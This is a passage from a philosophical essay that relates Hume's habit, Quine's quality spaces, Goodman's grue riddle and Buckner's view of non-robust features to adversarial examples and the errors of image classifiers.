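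Jerry Fodor objected in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that evolution cannot supply such an exact meaning. In the frog's pond, small dark moving things are nearly always flies. A frog that snapped at flies would have caught the same meals as one that snapped at small dark moving things, so natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. If the signal means only "small dark moving thing", snapping at the pellet is not an error. Millikan can reply that snapping helped because the things were nutritious, not because they were dark. This is a good reason to call snapping at the pellet a mistake, but it doesn't settle whether the signal means "fly", "food" or "something digestible".

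Millikan's approach gives a workable answer for classifiers because people use the labels. Someone who relies on "gibbon" to find gibbons gets a false result from the altered panda, whatever the network computed. But this standard comes from the users, and the training set alone leaves the same ambiguity as Fodor's pond, because faint patterns and visible gibbons occur together in its images and responding to either lowers the loss.

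### Looking like a bagel and being one

Zhou and Firestone propose that classifiers go wrong because they cannot express the difference between looking like something and being it. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it to be a dog, but a classifier must pick whichever label on its list fits best. A golden, rounded blob does look more like a bagel than like a baseball or a roof, so "bagel" may be a reasonable choice from that list.

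Forced choice explains some fooling images well, and part of CLIP's "iPod" error, but it isn't the whole explanation. If it were, people who have to choose from the same labels would pick the same ones as the network. They do for the chainlink fence, but for the orange curve and the other patterns with competing labels, they choose almost at random, while the network's confidence is over 99%.

CLIP can be fooled even without being forced to choose a label. It scores how similar a picture is to a caption, and its scores don't have to add up to 100%. Salvatore and colleagues report that real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise about 0.25. They produced images that scored at least 0.6 by starting from noise and following the gradient of the score. This worked just as well for a caption of random letters. So the fault can lie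 in the network's measure of similarity itself.

Perturbed images are a harder case for the proposal, because the altered panda doesn't look like a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could find a gibbon in it even if they knew the answer, and they suggest that human eyes may be too coarse to register the change. That may be true of the faintest changes, but Dujmović and colleagues point out that networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, which people can easily see. Models that answer in words can describe something as merely looking like a dog, yet some still described an altered panda as a dog.

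Some networks already judge what a thing is as well as what it looks like, for example by checking whether a face at the camera belongs to a living person, so the claim that networks have no means of doing this also goes too far. People usually make this judgement from appearance, recognising a rubber duck as a toy from its size, its shine and the bath around it. If they can't tell by looking, they pick it up. A classifier that returns one label from a fixed list makes no separate check of this kind, but adding one would not correct a measure of similarity that places a panda among the gibbons.

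## Habit and the innate spacing of qualities

People, like classifiers, judge new things by their similarity to old ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) that all our conclusions from experience rest on expecting similar effects from causes that look similar.

We expect a loaf of bread to feed us because loaves with the same colour and texture have fed us before. But colour and texture don't show why bread nourishes people, and the next loaf may look and feel the same without feeding us. According to Hume, no reasoning justifies the expectation. Logic doesn't justify it, because we can imagine without contradiction something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but burns like fire. Arguments from experience can't justify it either, because they already assume that the future will resemble the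 past.

Hume used eggs to argue that people don't reason from appearances to effects. Few things look more alike than eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. If we reasoned from look to taste, we could do it as well after one egg as after a hundred, because they all look the same. But we become confident only after many cases have turned out alike.

In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next chapter of the same book, Hume attributes this confidence to custom or habit. Repeating an act makes us inclined to do it again, without any reasoning. Someone who has often found flame and heat together expects heat when they see a flame. Babies and animals learn this way too, and Hume thought they could hardly be following an argument that philosophers had failed to find.

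A classifier with a single weight w can form a habit of this kind. Suppose its confidence that a flame is hot is

1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ)

which is the softmax formula for two classes with scores of w and 0. The weight starts at 0, so the confidence starts at 50%. Each time a flame turns out to be hot, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 raises w by one minus the current confidence. The confidence is 62% after one flame, 91% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The hundredth flame looks just like the first, but the weight has changed in the meantime.

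Hume also describes a child who touches a candle flame and then avoids every candle. One burn seems to be enough, which challenges the claim that confidence needs many repetitions. But a habit can form that quickly if the learning steps are large. For example, with a learning rate of 10, one burn raises the confidence to 99.3%.

Neither example explains why the child avoids other candles but not other white things or other things on tables. Repetition strengthens a habit only if the learner treats the new case as a repetition of the old one. Hume wrote about a similarity that nature has placed among objects, but he did not ask why people notice some similarities and ignore others.

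### Quine's argument

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traced our success at induction, the step from observed cases to new ones, to an innate flair for sorting things into kinds. His argument has six steps:

1. A learned response spreads unevenly to new cases. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle.
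2. It does so because, for that animal, the ellipse is more like the circle than the triangle is.
3. If all stimuli were equally alike, the response would spread to all of them equally, and the animal could never form a particular habit.
4. Learning can change how alike things seem, but it needs some differences in similarity to start from. So at least part of the spacing must be innate.
5. Natural selection explains why the innate spacing suits the world well enough for most everyday expectations to come true.
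6. Science later sorts things by other similarities, which support better predictions.

Quine called this built-in ordering of stimuli a quality space. Hume's account lacked the third step. *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020) quotes Quine putting this step more strongly, saying that without degrees of similarity a reward would attach the response "equally and indiscriminately to any and every future episode".

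This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of the spacing. Each figure has one coordinate for colour and one for shape, with the rewarded red circle at (0, 0), the pink ellipse at (1, 1) and the blue triangle at (3, 3). If the response halves with each unit of distance from the red circle, the ellipse, 1.41 units away, produces 38% of the full response, and the triangle, 4.24 units away, produces 5%. If every stimulus were one unit from every other, the ellipse, the triangle and a clap of thunder would all produce 50%.

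Two animals can also learn different things from the same reward. Suppose one counts colour differences double and the other counts shape differences double. Both are rewarded for the red circle and then see a pink triangle at (1, 3) and a blue circle at (3, 0). The pink triangle is closer to the red circle for the first animal, at 3.6 units against 6, while the blue circle is closer for the second, at 3 units against 6.1. The spacing is a form of inductive bias because it determines which rule an animal learns when several fit the rewarded case equally well.

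In *Learning incommensurate concepts*, Clatterbuck and Gentry apply the argument to a child who hears the word "yellow" beside a banana. The word might mean all yellow things, just this banana, or this banana and that blue car. If the child's innate spacing puts yellow nearer to orange than to blue, the child never considers the last possibility. The child only has to find where the region ends, for example how green something can be before it stops being yellow.

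The fourth step seems hard to reject, but it establishes only that some spacing must exist before any learning. It leaves open how much, and whether the spacing concerns colours, shapes or something simpler. A learner that merely treated nearly identical inputs as alike would meet this requirement.

### What natural selection can explain

Hume had already suggested that the habit of expecting similar effects from similar causes is an instinct given by nature, because human survival depends on it and reason is slow, often mistaken and absent in the first years of life. He compared it to our ability to use our limbs without knowing about the muscles and nerves that move them. He called the resulting match between our ideas and the course of nature a "pre-established harmony". Quine later used the same phrase for the match between different people's innate standards of similarity, which he attributed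 to natural selection.

Natural selection explains the fit but doesn't answer Hume's doubt. Animals whose expectations kept failing tended to leave fewer offspring, so the survivors inherited expectations that had worked. Concluding that those expectations will work tomorrow still assumes that tomorrow will be like the past. Quine accepted this because he wanted a scientific explanation of our success and did not think philosophy could justify science from outside.

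Selection can favour a spacing only for its effects in the conditions the animal's ancestors lived in, so it gives no reason to expect success where the old connection between appearance and effect no longer holds. Hume's instinct has the same limit. Evolving Thoughts' *Pattern recognition* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, adds that even in familiar conditions evolution secures only survival and reproduction. At best, it gives an animal a good balance between false alarms and misses.

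The categories people learn fit best where their livelihood depends on them, as two stories in the same post illustrate. When the biologist Ernst Mayr visited Papua, he and the local hunters distinguished the same species of birds, with one exception on which Western ornithologists also disagreed. When the ant specialist Edward O. Wilson made a similar comparison, he distinguished several dozen species of ants, while the local people named roughly three sorts, by colour or by whether they bit. Unlike birds, ants did not matter to the hunters. These anecdotes concern culture rather than inheritance, but selection for success works similarly in both.

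Colour is Quine's example of a quality that matters more to us than to physics. It helps people find food, and he wrote that "Color is king in our innate quality space" (quoted in Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds*). Chemists, by contrast, compare samples by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by their ancestors or genes. Khalidi writes that biologists first defined vertebrates as animals with a spinal column, but now define them mainly by common descent and include some animals without one. Medical categories can disappear, as the four humours did. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes the humours as possibly useful to our ancestors but no longer to us.

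People keep their old standard of similarity after they learn a new one. Quine writes, in a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that a person's sense of similarity "develops and changes and even turns multiple" with age. A chemist knows that water and hydrochloric acid are different substances but still sees that they look alike. A portrait brings an absent friend vividly to mind, as Hume noted, but no one expects it to answer a question. A classifier with one list of labels has to compress all the standards its makers care about into one set of scores.

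### The parts of a classifier

Quine's account has a rough counterpart in an image classifier, but the parts match unevenly.

| Quine's learner | Nearest part of a classifier | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Innate spacing | The design of the layers and the random starting weights | Training rearranges most of the network's spacing |
| Reward | The correct label, which enters through the loss | People choose the label, and a wrong answer has no effect on the network's survival |
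| Habit | The trained weights, most clearly those of the last layer | The same training steps change both the habit and the spacing |
| Natural selection | Developers keep designs that do well on tests | The tests usually cover one task and one source of pictures |
| Revision by science | Developers change the data, the labels or the method of training | The network does not question its own categories |

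Even an untrained network has an innate spacing, since it turns any two pictures into feature vectors some distance apart. In a convolutional network, pooling tends to keep a picture close to a copy shifted by one pixel, even before training. But random weights contain no information about pandas, so the difference between pandas and gibbons in feature space comes from the training pictures.

The comparison works better when developers reuse a trained network. For example, they might take a network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer to distinguish two kinds of mushroom. The feature space then exists before the first mushroom is shown, just as the quality space exists before the first red circle is shown. The earlier training corresponds to natural selection, and training the new layer corresponds to learning the habit.

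The limit on selection then applies to the network too. Training kept the features that lowered the loss on ordinary photographs. Their past success is evidence that they will work on more photographs from the same source, but not that they will work on pictures someone has searched for to make them fail, such as the altered panda.

Animals' ancestors often faced opponents that exploited their senses, such as prey that looked like leaves or wasps. Ordinary training includes no such opponent, which may partly explain why a network's spacing is easier to exploit. Adversarial training adds a limited one. Animals can still be fooled despite their evolutionary history. Gull chicks, for example, peck at a red rod.

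An animal also uses the same senses for many purposes, such as finding food, recognising its young and avoiding a fall, so a spacing of qualities that helped with one purpose but ruined the others would harm it. A classifier is trained only to predict labels, so a faint pattern that slightly improves its predictions can strongly affect its feature space, even if it would make other tasks harder. This fits the finding that non-robust features help much less when a network has to fill in missing parts of a picture or remove noise.

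### Innate kinds

In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (JMC, 1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy objected that Quine allowed for innate similarity but overlooked the possibility that some kinds are innate as well. Quine supposed that a child has to learn what counts as one apple. McCarthy thought it more likely that people are born able to pick out separate objects, or at least learn to do so long before they learn to speak.

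McCarthy concluded that colour is probably not among the first similarities that matter to a child. Children find "apple" easier than "yellow", though one would expect the opposite if they began with a space of colours, and parents who try to teach colour words early have little success. He also mentioned research suggesting that the division into separate colours is innate, so children only have to learn the names.

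The order in which children learn words is weak evidence about what they see. A child might distinguish yellow from red and still struggle to discover that a word refers to a thing's colour rather than the thing itself. But this difficulty partly supports McCarthy, since it suggests that children expect a new word to name an object. His view also fits the results of Geirhos and colleagues' conflict test, in which adults overwhelmingly chose the category that matched an object's shape.

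Quine doubted that kinds were as basic as similarity. Hubálek (2025), in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism*, quotes a note in which Quine wrote, "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds." Quine added that biological species are unusually clear-cut, while most terms apply by degrees. This claim about the world doesn't contradict McCarthy's claim about the learner, because a child could be born with sharp categories even if nature had only degrees of similarity.

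An ordinary classifier starts with no innate grasp of kinds or objects, since nothing in its input marks which pixels belong to the banana and which to the table. If Brown and colleagues are right about programs that label each object separately, an innate grasp of objects would solve only part of the problem, because it would keep the banana correctly labeled but the sticker could still be mislabeled.

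McCarthy also suggested restricting the hypotheses a learner can form. A green leaf is an instance of "all non-black things are non-ravens", which is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black", yet nobody studies ravens by looking at leaves. A baby avoids the puzzle because it can't formulate the sentence about non-black things. McCarthy proposed giving a robot a similarly limited language for its hypotheses, so that it would avoid the problem without solving it. A network's design also restricts its hypotheses, but far less. Convolution excludes some rules that depend on exact position but still allows countless rules that depend on faint patterns.

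### Learning a new space

Jerry Fodor went much further than McCarthy. As Clatterbuck and Gentry reconstruct his argument, learning a concept means confirming a hypothesis about what it applies to, and people can't confirm a hypothesis they can't represent. So they can learn only concepts that they can already express using other concepts. Fodor also thought that most everyday concepts, such as "avocado" and "doorknob", can't be defined in simpler terms, so they must be innate or arise through some process other than rational learning.

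Quine's spacing could avoid this problem because a child doesn't need to represent what all yellow things have in common, since a disposition to treat them alike is enough. But Clatterbuck and Gentry argue that a fixed space has a similar problem. To be useful, it has to limit which regions can be concepts. A natural limit is that they must be convex, meaning that every point between two points in a concept also belongs to it. A learner with a fixed space of perceived qualities could then learn only simple perceptual categories.

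If a picture with two patches, each dark (0) or light (1), is plotted as a point in the plane, "matching" and "different" can't be two separate convex concepts. The patches match in (0, 0) and (1, 1) and differ in (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), so if both concepts were convex regions, that point would belong to both.

Clatterbuck and Gentry's answer is that learning can transform the space itself and create new similarities. They take their models from data analysis and machine learning. In the example, two hidden units are enough to compute a new coordinate from the brightness x and y of the patches:

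z = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Both matching pictures now have z = 0 and both of the others have z = 1, so a single cut separates them.

In the last layer of a deep network, the region for each class is always convex, because it lies on one side of several flat boundaries. This gives the classes the simple form that a Quinean learner needs. But the earlier layers can bend and fold pixel space in almost any way to produce that form, so the corresponding region of pixel space may be very irregular. Part of the region for "gibbon" can lie right beside a photograph of a panda.

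A new space also removes some differences. In the example, z is the same for two dark patches as for two light ones, so it can be used to judge whether patches match but not whether it is night. The metamers that people can't recognise show that real networks lose differences in the same way.

Fodor could reply that the network has learned nothing radically new, because its design fixed in advance every function its weights could express, and training only selected one. This is true, but it makes "innate" mean very little. A large network's design allows for "avocado" and also for an immense number of categories that no one will ever use, so the categories it learns depend mostly on training.

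Cameron Buckner defends what he calls moderate empiricism, a position between Fodor's and the blank slate. A mind may start with general-purpose machinery, such as a capacity for abstraction, but it gets its ideas of particular kinds from experience. Convolutional networks fit this view because the same layers can learn to recognise pandas, ships or tumours. They show that a system can learn to sort such things without innate concepts of them, but not that people learn that way.

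The failures show that general machinery trained on labelled photographs can produce a spacing of qualities very different from ours. A nativist can argue that the networks lack something people are born with, perhaps McCarthy's objects, while an empiricist can argue that they lack the right experience, since changes to training alone have made networks respond more like people. But robust networks still disagree with people more than people disagree with one another, and nobody knows whether richer experience would remove the difference.

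### Habit as a skill of exploration

Hume, Quine and the classifier all start with something presented to the learner. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), instead treated habit as a bodily skill. A practised typist can find every letter without being able to say where it is on the keyboard. A blind person used to a stick feels the ground at its tip and no longer notices the pressure in the hand. Learning to see is partly learning such a skill, including how far away to stand and what a step to the side should bring into view.

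Merleau-Ponty described a walker who mistakes a patch of sunlight on the path for a flat stone. The walker is already prepared to feel something smooth and firm underfoot, and discovers the error on coming closer. Hume had said something similar about flames, whose heat we expect to discover "upon a nearer approach". But Hume thought the expectation was an idea that custom adds to what we see, whereas Merleau-Ponty thought the readiness to approach was part of seeing the stone.

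A perceiver who can move can find out that a printed face is flat. Suppose a camera is 50 centimetres from the tip of a person's nose, and the ears are 10 centimetres further back. If the camera moves 5 centimetres sideways, the direction to the nose changes by 5.7 degrees, but the direction to a point level with the ears changes by about 4.8. The nose therefore shifts by almost a degree relative to the ears, or about 16 pixels in a camera with 1,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. On a print, the nose and ears are at almost the same distance from the camera, so they shift nearly together.

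A video provides this evidence only if the system has a record of how its camera moved or can prompt the person to move. Otherwise, an attacker can play a recording of a real head turning. A silicone mask would still pass this test because it has depth, so the system would need other evidence, such as warmth or skin movement.

People's earlier movements may help explain why the altered panda doesn't fool them, even though they recognise it on a flat screen without moving and would learn nothing more about the animal by walking around the screen. Someone who has walked around many animals has seen each of them from hundreds of angles and in changing light, and could learn from this which features stay with the animal. A network that learns from separate photographs gets much less of this evidence. Testing this possible explanation would mean training otherwise similar networks, some on still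 pictures and others on views they selected themselves.

A learner that explores still needs Quine's innate spacing of qualities, because it has to recognise a nose seen from one angle as the same nose seen from another. Exploration is also not a general defence against engineered inputs. A robot that moved around the table to check its first answer about the toaster patch could well classify it as a toaster from every side.

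## Goodman's riddle and the status of non-robust features

Hume thought that repetition forms our expectations, and Quine added that we must first treat the new case as similar to the old ones. Nelson Goodman pointed out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that any set of observations repeats many regularities at once, and that we expect only some of them to continue. Non-robust features make this a practical problem, because networks rely on regularities in photographs that people don't notice.

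### Green and grue

An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then, so it doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

| Emerald first examined in | Colour | Green? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Green | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 | Green | Yes | Yes |
| 2031 | Green | Yes | No |
| 2031 | Blue | No | Yes |

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Then every one is also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But an emerald that nobody examines until 2031 should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. One could invent a similar word for any other colour, so the same observations would support any prediction about that emerald's colour.

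Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about new cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are. The two inferences have the same logical form, so form can't explain why only the first is good.

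Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" doesn't. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word that mentions a date.

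Appealing to simplicity runs into the same difficulty, because every theory is simple in some language. Scorzato points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction* that anyone can invent a symbol, Ξ, that stands for everything a theory asserts, and then write the theory as Ξ = 0.

A classifier faces Goodman's problem with every training set. In the earlier example of three-by-three-pixel pictures, 4,096 rules fit the 500 labelled pictures but disagree about the other 12. One of these rules matches the rule people would choose on the 500 labelled pictures and gives the opposite answer on the other 12, much like grue. The network's inductive bias determines which rule it projects.

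### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer was that we project the predicates we have projected before. "Green" is well entrenched because people have used it in a great many predictions, while "grue" has almost no such history. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it meets four conditions:

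- Some observed cases support it.
- No observed case contradicts it.
- Some cases remain to be examined.
- Better entrenched hypotheses override all those that conflict with it.

"All emeralds are grue" meets every condition except the last.

Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, like Hume's appeal to habit, explains what we do without showing that we are right to do it. For people who had always said "grue", "grue" would be the entrenched word. Scorzato doubts that entrenchment describes scientific practice correctly. It gives no rule for counting past uses, for instance whether thousands of experiments at home outweigh one at the CERN physics laboratory. It would also favour an old theory patched with exceptions over a simple new one.

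Entrenchment does not clearly settle the status of non-robust features either, because whether they are entrenched depends on whose predictions count. People have no words for most of them and have never knowingly used them to predict anything, but networks use them constantly.

### Natural properties as convex regions

Quine traced our preference for green over grue to natural selection. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric criterion for natural properties. A conceptual space has one dimension for each quality, such as hue, saturation and brightness for colour, and things that people find similar lie close together. A property is a region of the space. Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties are convex regions, so anything between two instances is also an instance.

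Grue fails this test. We can plot each emerald by its hue and the date it was first examined, with green at 120 degrees on the colour wheel and blue at 240. A green emerald first examined in mid-2029 and a blue one first examined in mid-2031 are both grue. A turquoise emerald first examined in mid-2030 lies halfway between them, but it is not blue and therefore not grue. Green passes because it covers the same band of hues at every date.

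Convex regions are also easy to remember. If each colour word has one best example and every shade takes the word of the nearest example, all the regions are convex, and a person needs to remember only the examples. But some convex regions, such as "not black", are not natural properties. "Not black" is convex because black lies at the edge of colour space. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, therefore require more than convexity and identify natural concepts with the cells of an optimally designed similarity space.

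Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, a critique published in the journal *Philosophia*, reconstructs Gärdenfors's answer to Goodman as three claims:

1. The concepts we project most readily are convex.
2. Convex concepts have been the most successful in reasoning.
3. They have been successful because they are natural.

Only the claim about naturalness could justify our choices, since the others describe what we do and how well it has worked. Gärdenfors uses "natural" to mean suited to human minds, which evolution has adapted to their surroundings. Scholz replies that evolution can favour poor reasoning. For example, a hiker who often mistakes boulders for bears may live longer than one who sometimes mistakes a bear for a boulder. Gärdenfors could answer that science corrects such biases, but then the success of science would justify our choices, and naturalness would add nothing.

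Scholz's remedy is to require that natural concepts also match the structure of the world, because otherwise the success of vaccines and rockets would be a miracle. This may explain why some concepts have worked, but it doesn't help anyone pick them out in advance. Scholz accepts that, at first sight, the requirement makes no practical difference when distinguishing projectible predicates from others.

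Another problem is that convexity depends on the choice of space. If someone replaced the hue dimension with one that runs from grue to bleen, grue would form a straight band and green would jump at the end of 2029. Scorzato defends convexity by applying it only to direct measurements. A single direct measurement gives a value with an unbroken range of error. For example, nobody measures a room's temperature once and reports that it is about 20 degrees or about 30, but nothing in between.

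Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour around midnight on 31 December 2029, using a clock that may be a minute wrong. In ordinary terms, the result is a small range of green hues within a minute of midnight. In terms of grue and bleen, the result splits in two, because the emerald is grue if the time was before midnight and bleen if it was after. So people measure colour and time directly, and must calculate from them whether something is grue. Even in 2040, someone looking at an emerald in a drawer could see that it is green, but would need a record of when it was first examined to tell whether it is grue.

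Scorzato concedes that convexity is not enough, because physics depends on quantities that nobody can measure, and a theory made only of convex properties can still be a crude rule with a long list of exceptions. He therefore also compares theories by the length of their shortest statement, allowing only restatements that keep the same measurements at the same precision. This restriction excludes Ξ = 0 in most cases, and it makes the grue theory longer because "grue" takes an extra step to define.

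Non-robust features pass the measurement test. Many are roughly weighted sums of pixel values, and if each value is uncertain within an unbroken range, so is the sum. Scorzato's account gives a good reason to prefer green to grue, but convexity alone is not a reason to reject a faint pattern in a photograph.

### Every classifier has convex classes

In a classifier's final feature space, each class occupies a convex region because it lies on one side of each of its flat boundaries. This follows from the form of the last layer alone, so it holds even for a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels. Convexity in this space therefore can't prevent or help detect errors such as the altered panda landing in the "gibbon" region or a fooling image landing in the "starfish" region.

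The earlier layers could even make grue convex. A network that receives an emerald's hue and date can closely approximate a new coordinate that equals the hue before 2030 and the hue minus 120 degrees afterwards. On this coordinate, all grue things lie near 120 degrees. Training searches for a space in which the given labels form convex regions, so it makes the choice of space that the argument about grue and bleen leaves open.

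Gärdenfors could reply that a network's feature space is not a conceptual space, because researchers derive conceptual spaces from people's judgements of similarity. In a conceptual space, the panda and its altered copy occupy the same point. No region can include one and exclude the other, so the network's gibbon category isn't a region in that space. This reply excludes the network's category, but only because people can't see the difference between the two pictures.

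### Buckner's argument

Is that a good enough reason? Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that it may not be. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Non-robust features help predict the class of photographs the network has not seen.
2. Our reason for trusting a predicate such as "green" is pragmatic: relying on it has led to successful predictions.
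3. So the fact that people can't see a feature is no reason to reject it.

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. The second premise comes from Quine, who thought the innate sense of similarity that evolution gave us was a useful starting point but expected mature sciences to stop relying on it. Buckner suggests that networks may offer science a different starting point, not limited by human eyesight and ancestry.

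Buckner's main example is protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins the first time it entered an international competition. Buckner speculates that such networks detect complex patterns along the whole chain that predict the shape but that people can't understand. If so, rejecting every feature people can't understand would mean giving up good predictions.

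Relying on such patterns might mean giving up understanding, since explanations based on them may never feel like explanations. Buckner answers that explanations have other virtues, such as accuracy, precision and not depending on background conditions. Non-robust features may be accurate, but they do depend on background conditions, because a small change to the picture can reverse them.

Buckner also treats "non-robust" as meaning incomprehensible to people, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define it by how easily a small change reverses the feature. A feature can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that people can't. A bird could rely on such a contrast, and the contrast could be large and hard to alter. Buckner's argument addresses the objection that people can't see non-robust features,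 but not the objection that small changes easily reverse them.

### Noise, hidden property or artefact

Buckner doesn't conclude that science should trust every predictive feature. He distinguishes three things that a network may have found.

Noise is a chance pattern in the training set. It doesn't help classify new photographs, so an ordinary test can expose it. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that at least some non-robust features are more than noise.

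A real property that people can't perceive would be like the contrasts in plumage that birds can see and people can't. Those contrasts are properties of the feathers.

An artefact is a pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and the method of observing it. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene, and its shape depends on the lens. Buckner also gives the example of a forest in Germany where he used to cycle. Sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

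The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. A signal that jumps between −1 and 1 can be approximated by adding sine waves:

(4/π) · [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …]

Just after each jump up, the sum of the waves rises too high, peaking at about 1.182 with 5 waves and about 1.179 with 125. Increasing the number of waves from 5 to 125 moves the peak 25 times closer to the jump but hardly lowers it. The peak is therefore useful for locating the jump but misleading about how high the signal goes.

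Artefacts are hard to define because what counts as one also depends on purpose. Lens flares are usually flaws, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of them into a *Star Trek* film.

### Telling them apart

Success on unseen photographs can't separate artefacts from real properties, because both predict. Buckner proposes several other kinds of evidence.

Researchers could look for the origin of each type of feature. Early image generators produced faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these to the way the networks enlarged pictures and reduced them by changing that step. A similar account of non-robust features would link particular features to particular designs or training settings.

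Sorting the features into types would help, and Buckner takes up two types described by Gabriel Goh. An ensemble combines many weak features into a useful one, which Buckner thinks science might keep. He describes the combination as robust, but a sum of 10,000 weak cues can be reliable and still easy to reverse. A containment mixes a useful robust feature with a useless brittle one, like Nakkiran's altered measure of furriness. Of all the features, this type is the closest to grue, because it differs from the ordinary measure only in pictures unlike those observed so far. Science can drop containments because a better feature is always available.

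Another test is triangulation, which means studying the same data by different methods and giving more weight to features that keep appearing. So far, non-robust features recur across network designs but not across ways of training. They could be artefacts of training with labels, or they may be of little use for other tasks.

Buckner also suggests testing whether a feature is real by intervening on it. Medicine that stops the migraine aura changes nothing in the forest, but if chemists could use a network's patterns to make a protein fold in a chosen way, the patterns would probably be real. This test is too strict for photographs. Painting stripes on a horse doesn't turn it into a zebra, yet a zebra's stripes are real, so a faint pattern could also be real even though adding it to a picture of a panda doesn't turn the panda into a gibbon. Buckner allows that the test may be too strict for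 some sciences.

Researchers could learn more by changing the conditions under which the pattern arises, for example by photographing the same animals with different cameras, lighting and file compression. A pattern that persists across these changes is probably a property of the animal's fur or shape, while one that changes with the camera is an artefact of photography. If the pattern appears only in the calculations of one network design, it comes from the network.

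### When someone sets the feature

Buckner's second premise is that successful prediction justifies trust, but predictions that succeed under normal conditions may fail when someone controls the evidence. For example, if a faint pattern appears in 90 of 100 gibbon photographs and 10 of 100 panda photographs, a classifier can use it to help tell the two apart, but it may then mislabel a panda photograph to which someone has added the pattern.

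| How the pattern gets there | Gibbon pictures with it | Panda pictures with it | Chance that a picture with it shows a gibbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| It occurs naturally | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Someone adds it to every picture | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Someone removes it from gibbons and adds it to pandas | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The 90% figure was correct, and more ordinary photographs would confirm it, but it doesn't apply once the pattern no longer depends on the animal.

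Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, give two conditions under which projection is reliable. The sample must be random, and choosing it must not change which objects have the property, apart from the fact of being in the sample, a condition they call domain stability. An examined green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would have been bleen instead of grue.

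They tested this with simulated samples of 100 objects from a population of 10,000. For an ordinary property such as green, the share in the sample differed from the share in the population by less than 4 percentage points on average, however common the property was. They also tried a property like grue, which an object has if it is green and in the sample, or not green and outside it. If all 10,000 objects are green, everything in the sample has this property but only 1% of the population does, so projecting from the sample is wrong by 99 percentage points.

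Thorn and Schurz rely on the claim that colour belongs to an object itself, whatever happens to other things. Someone who thought in terms of grue might dispute this. Thorn and Schurz answer that common sense and science support the claim, but they don't try to convince a complete sceptic.

Many non-robust features resemble green more than grue, because a faint pattern in a photograph doesn't depend on whether anyone later picks that photograph for training. It is therefore reasonable to expect the pattern to remain informative in more photographs from the same source. But an attacker doesn't draw pictures at random from that source and also changes the pattern, so the conditions that justified this expectation no longer hold.

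A defender of Buckner could object that people can also fake visible features, for example by painting stripes on a horse. But that takes a much larger change, and the horse keeps its shape, so most people would still recognise it. Reversing a faint pattern in the panda's picture changes almost nothing and leaves all the evidence that people use, yet the network gives the wrong answer.

Freiesleben (2023) similarly argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that even if some texture on the panda is typical of gibbons, the animal's shape should count for more. He thinks engineered inputs show that networks often fail to learn how important each feature is or what causal role it plays. One of his examples is a loan-approval program that can change its decision if the applicant buys a bird. Even if people with more pets repay their loans more often, buying a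 pet doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

Whether to trust a non-robust feature depends on where people use it. An astronomer sorting telescope images may reasonably use any feature that predicts well, as long as the instruments stay the same, because no one can alter the sky to fool the classifier. But a camera that controls a door faces people who want to fool it, so a feature that anyone can easily reverse is poor evidence there, whether or not people can see it.

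### Concepts that people don't have

Buckner's proposal raises the question of how many of a network's features are foreign to people. Freiesleben considers a network that tells sweaters from shoes and describes four kinds of feature it could use:

- Features that define the class, such as the shape of a sweater.
- Typical signs that people also use, such as shoelaces.
- Typical signs that people don't use, such as a texture common in knitted fabric.
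- Accidents of the dataset, such as a background colour.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably use all four. They can't rely only on accidents of one dataset, because developers often reuse parts of a trained network for a new task with good results. Perturbed images suggest that networks don't rely only on human concepts either. He speculates that there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

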